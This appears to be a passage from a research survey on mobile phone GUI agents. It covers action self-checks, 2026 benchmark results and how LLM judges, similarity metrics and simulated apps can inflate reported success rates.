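The checks missed more than half of the wrong actions. The agent corrected just over a quarter of those they caught, and it also replaced some right actions with wrong ones. An action counted as wrong if it differed from the recorded answer, so a few of the wrong actions may have been good alternatives. The checks also roughly halved the agent's speed.

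A more basic limit is that the check works mainly because the action has already happened. In a further test, the judge saw the old screen with the planned tap marked on it, not the screen that the tap produced, and the gain in task success shrank from 5.65 points to 0.70. Mobile3M contains recorded screens, so the agent can go back without consequences, but on a real phone the judge would see a problem with a payment only after it had gone through.

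MobileUse combines three checks: one on single actions, one on recent steps when the agent seems stuck, and one on the whole task when the agent is about to stop. With all three, the agent completed 18 of the 59 tasks it had failed without them, but failed four of the 57 it had completed. The whole-task check raised success from 46.7% to 52.8% on medium tasks and from 24.7% to 31.6% on hard ones, but hardly changed it on easy ones.

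MobileUse can skip checking an action when the model assigns a high probability to the type of action it chose. Skipping these checks raised the overall success rate from 58.6% to 61.6%, because checking sometimes led the agent to abandon a correct action. With a stricter threshold, the agent skipped more than 85% of the checks and lost less than 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues describe the checks as almost useless for a model as small as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with which the full system completed 21.6% of the tasks. A builder who wants to run a small model on the phone should therefore start with rules, visit counts and user confirmation, which don't depend on the model's ability to criticise itself.

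### General models, trained agents and the standings of 2026

In May 2026, Sui and colleagues compared general-purpose vision models with models trained specifically to operate screens. Each agent had up to 60 steps and 40 minutes per task on a real phone. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Type | Tasks completed | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 62.0% | 14.7 |
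| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 58.6% | 30.0 |
| Seed1.8 | General | 46.3% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Trained for screens | 42.3% | 7.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | General | 33.1% | 19.7 |
| Step-GUI-8B | Trained for screens | 29.1% | 3.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Trained for screens | 21.6% | 25.6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Trained for screens | 9.7% | 2.6 |

Differences in recovery may help explain the gap. In the logs, when a pop-up appeared or a tap led to the wrong page, the leading general models were better at going back or making a new plan, while the trained agents tended to continue on the wrong path or fall into a loop. This may be partly due to their training data, since recordings of successful tasks contain few mistakes and so few examples of recovery.

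Model size is another possible cause. Most of the trained agents are small open models, and the leading general models are large proprietary ones, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size. UI-TARS-1.5, a large proprietary system trained for screens, did better than GLM-4.6V.

The leading general models were instead limited by their speed. Gemini 3 Pro took 30 seconds per step and often ran out of time on long tasks. Slow replies also led to taps on elements that had moved while the model was working.

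By October 2026 the scores were considerably higher. Wang and colleagues list these success rates:

| Model | Type | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Proprietary, general | 81.0% | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary, general | not given | 62.4% | not given |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Open, trained for screens | 80.2% | 65.8% | not given |
| MAI-UI-8B | Open, trained for screens | 70.7% | 27.5% | not given |
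| Qwen3.5-9B | Open, general | 57.8% | 18.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after Trace2World training | Open, trained for screens | 63.2% | 27.4% | 58.3% |

The best AndroidDaily score rose by almost 18 points in five months. Midscene's developers report 93.1% on AndroidWorld, which is higher than any score in the table.

Trained agents are no longer clearly behind. UI-Venus-2-9B, which has about nine billion parameters, has the highest MobileWorld score in the table and nearly matches Qwen3.7-Plus on AndroidWorld. But an agent that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. MAI-UI-8B beat the untrained Qwen3.5-9B by about 13 points on AndroidWorld, yet its AndroidDaily score from May is 37 points below Qwen3.5-9B's score from October. Two teams ran the AndroidDaily tests months apart, and commercial apps change in that time, but differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain such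 a large gap.

### How scoring can mislead

AndroidWorld can inspect an app's data to check whether a task is complete. Commercial apps don't expose that data, so benchmarks that use them often rely on a language model to judge completion.

In early 2024, AndroidArena already used GPT-4 to judge from the record of each run whether the task had succeeded. As evidence that the judge was sound, Xing and colleagues report that its verdicts correlated at 0.87 and 0.91 with two measures of how closely the agent had followed a human's sequence of actions. But a correlation shows only that scores rise and fall together, so a judge that was consistently too generous could correlate perfectly and still get individual verdicts wrong.

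The published averages give some reason for caution about the judge's verdicts, as does the fact that GPT-4 was judging its own runs. One of the two measures is how far through the human's action sequence the agent's last matching action falls, as a fraction, so a run that matches the final action scores 1. On single-app tasks, GPT-4 averaged 0.689 on this measure, but the judge passed 75.9% of its runs. If every passed run had matched the final human action, the average would have been at least 0.759, so the judge must have passed at least 7% of the tasks without that match. Some of those runs probably took another good route, but others may have failed.

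Sui and colleagues tested their judge more directly. People reviewed 879 runs in three rounds and found that 213 had succeeded and 666 had failed. Five models then judged the same runs under the same instructions. The last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | – | – | 24.2% |
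| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 25 | 31.2% |
| Seed1.8 | 105 | 38 | 31.9% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 121 | 18 | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151 | 20 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 23 | 53.4% |

As a judge, GPT-4o would have reported a success rate more than double the true one. It marked four in ten failed runs as successful, mostly because it overlooked small details such as a wrong item in the basket. All five judges overestimated success. They are therefore least reliable on near misses, which matter most in a study of valid but wrong actions.

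AndroidDaily uses Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the five judges. If its error rates were the same for every agent, a true success rate of 20% would appear as about 28%, and one of 65% as about 62%. The judge would therefore make weak agents look better than they are and narrow the gaps between agents. It may also favour the two top agents, which are from the same model family. The error counts can't rule this out because they combine all agents.

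Human judges also make mistakes. On 100 hard cases, five people without special training agreed with the expert verdict only 49% to 60% of the time. With a written list of what to check, they reached 56% to 67%, while the automatic judge reached 73%. A specific checklist is probably the easiest way to improve either kind of judge.

Fixed scoring programs can also accept bad replies. The similarity test for WikiHow answers, for example, could pass a reply that only repeated the question. If the question is "What do I need to cook filet mignon?" and the reference is "To cook filet mignon you need salt, pepper and oil", a reply that repeats the question shares most of its words with the reference but contains no information. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, AgentLM-7B's success rate on question tasks was 0%. A program could catch this particular error by ignoring words that already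 appear in the question.

Simulated apps can also inflate scores. In one reconstruction of a Chinese delivery app, tapping "Disable quick pay" changed the setting immediately, but the real app asks for confirmation first. An agent that stops after that tap passes a check of the final setting in the simulation, but would leave the setting unchanged on a real phone. When Wang and colleagues ran 100 tasks both in simulation and on real phones, 10.7% of their final agent's results were successes only in the simulation.

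### Two readings of an invalid response

An invalid response may be a sensible action written in a form the harness doesn't accept, which training or constrained decoding can correct. A more worrying possibility is that the model doesn't track what the phone and the harness allow, so it outputs an action that doesn't exist or refers to an element that isn't there. In that case, if the harness blocks the invalid reply, the same failure will produce a valid but useless tap.

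The first reading clearly fits some cases, such as GPT-4's answers that were complete apart from an extra line break. Training also removes invalid replies quickly, as it did for the AgentLM models, and by 2025 BacktrackAgent's rule check found few errors.

Success sometimes rises sharply once replies are valid, but not reliably, which suggests that format isn't the only problem. AgentLM-13B produced far fewer invalid actions than LLaMA-2-13B but completed hardly more of the 150 WikiHow tasks. AgentLM-70B completed 15 more tasks than LLaMA-2-70B, but its training covered decisions as well as format, so the gain can't be credited to valid replies alone.

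The second reading fits requests such as READ(4), where the model seems to treat reading as something the phone has to do. It also fits the errors that remain once the format errors are gone. An agent that taps the same dead button five times is ignoring clear evidence that the button does nothing. GPT-4 did this in AndroidArena even though it rarely broke the required format. But loops have other possible causes, such as a history that omits the result of each action. Adding a simple count of earlier visits helped, which suggests that the model could use the information once it was in the prompt.

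Trace2World's training roughly halved the loops, so poor tracking is not a fixed limit of language models, though it is harder to correct than a misplaced bracket.

In one case from AndroidDaily, an agent had to select pizza on a menu that had none, and it tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When Sui and colleagues showed the same model the same picture and asked an ordinary question, it recognised that there was no pizza. It didn't use this ability when the prompt also contained a list of actions, a history and a required format. Sui and colleagues count this failure among the main weaknesses of the trained agents, though they don't report how often it happened.

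The evidence favours the first reading for errors of layout and punctuation, and gives the second some support for invented actions and missing elements. An experiment could separate them more cleanly by collecting the screens on which a model names a non-existent element, blocking that ID and letting the model choose again. The new choice should be right about as often as on other screens of similar difficulty if the problem is only one of form, and much less often if the model has lost track of the screen. The screens would have to contain the correct target, because otherwise even a perfect model could only scroll or go back.
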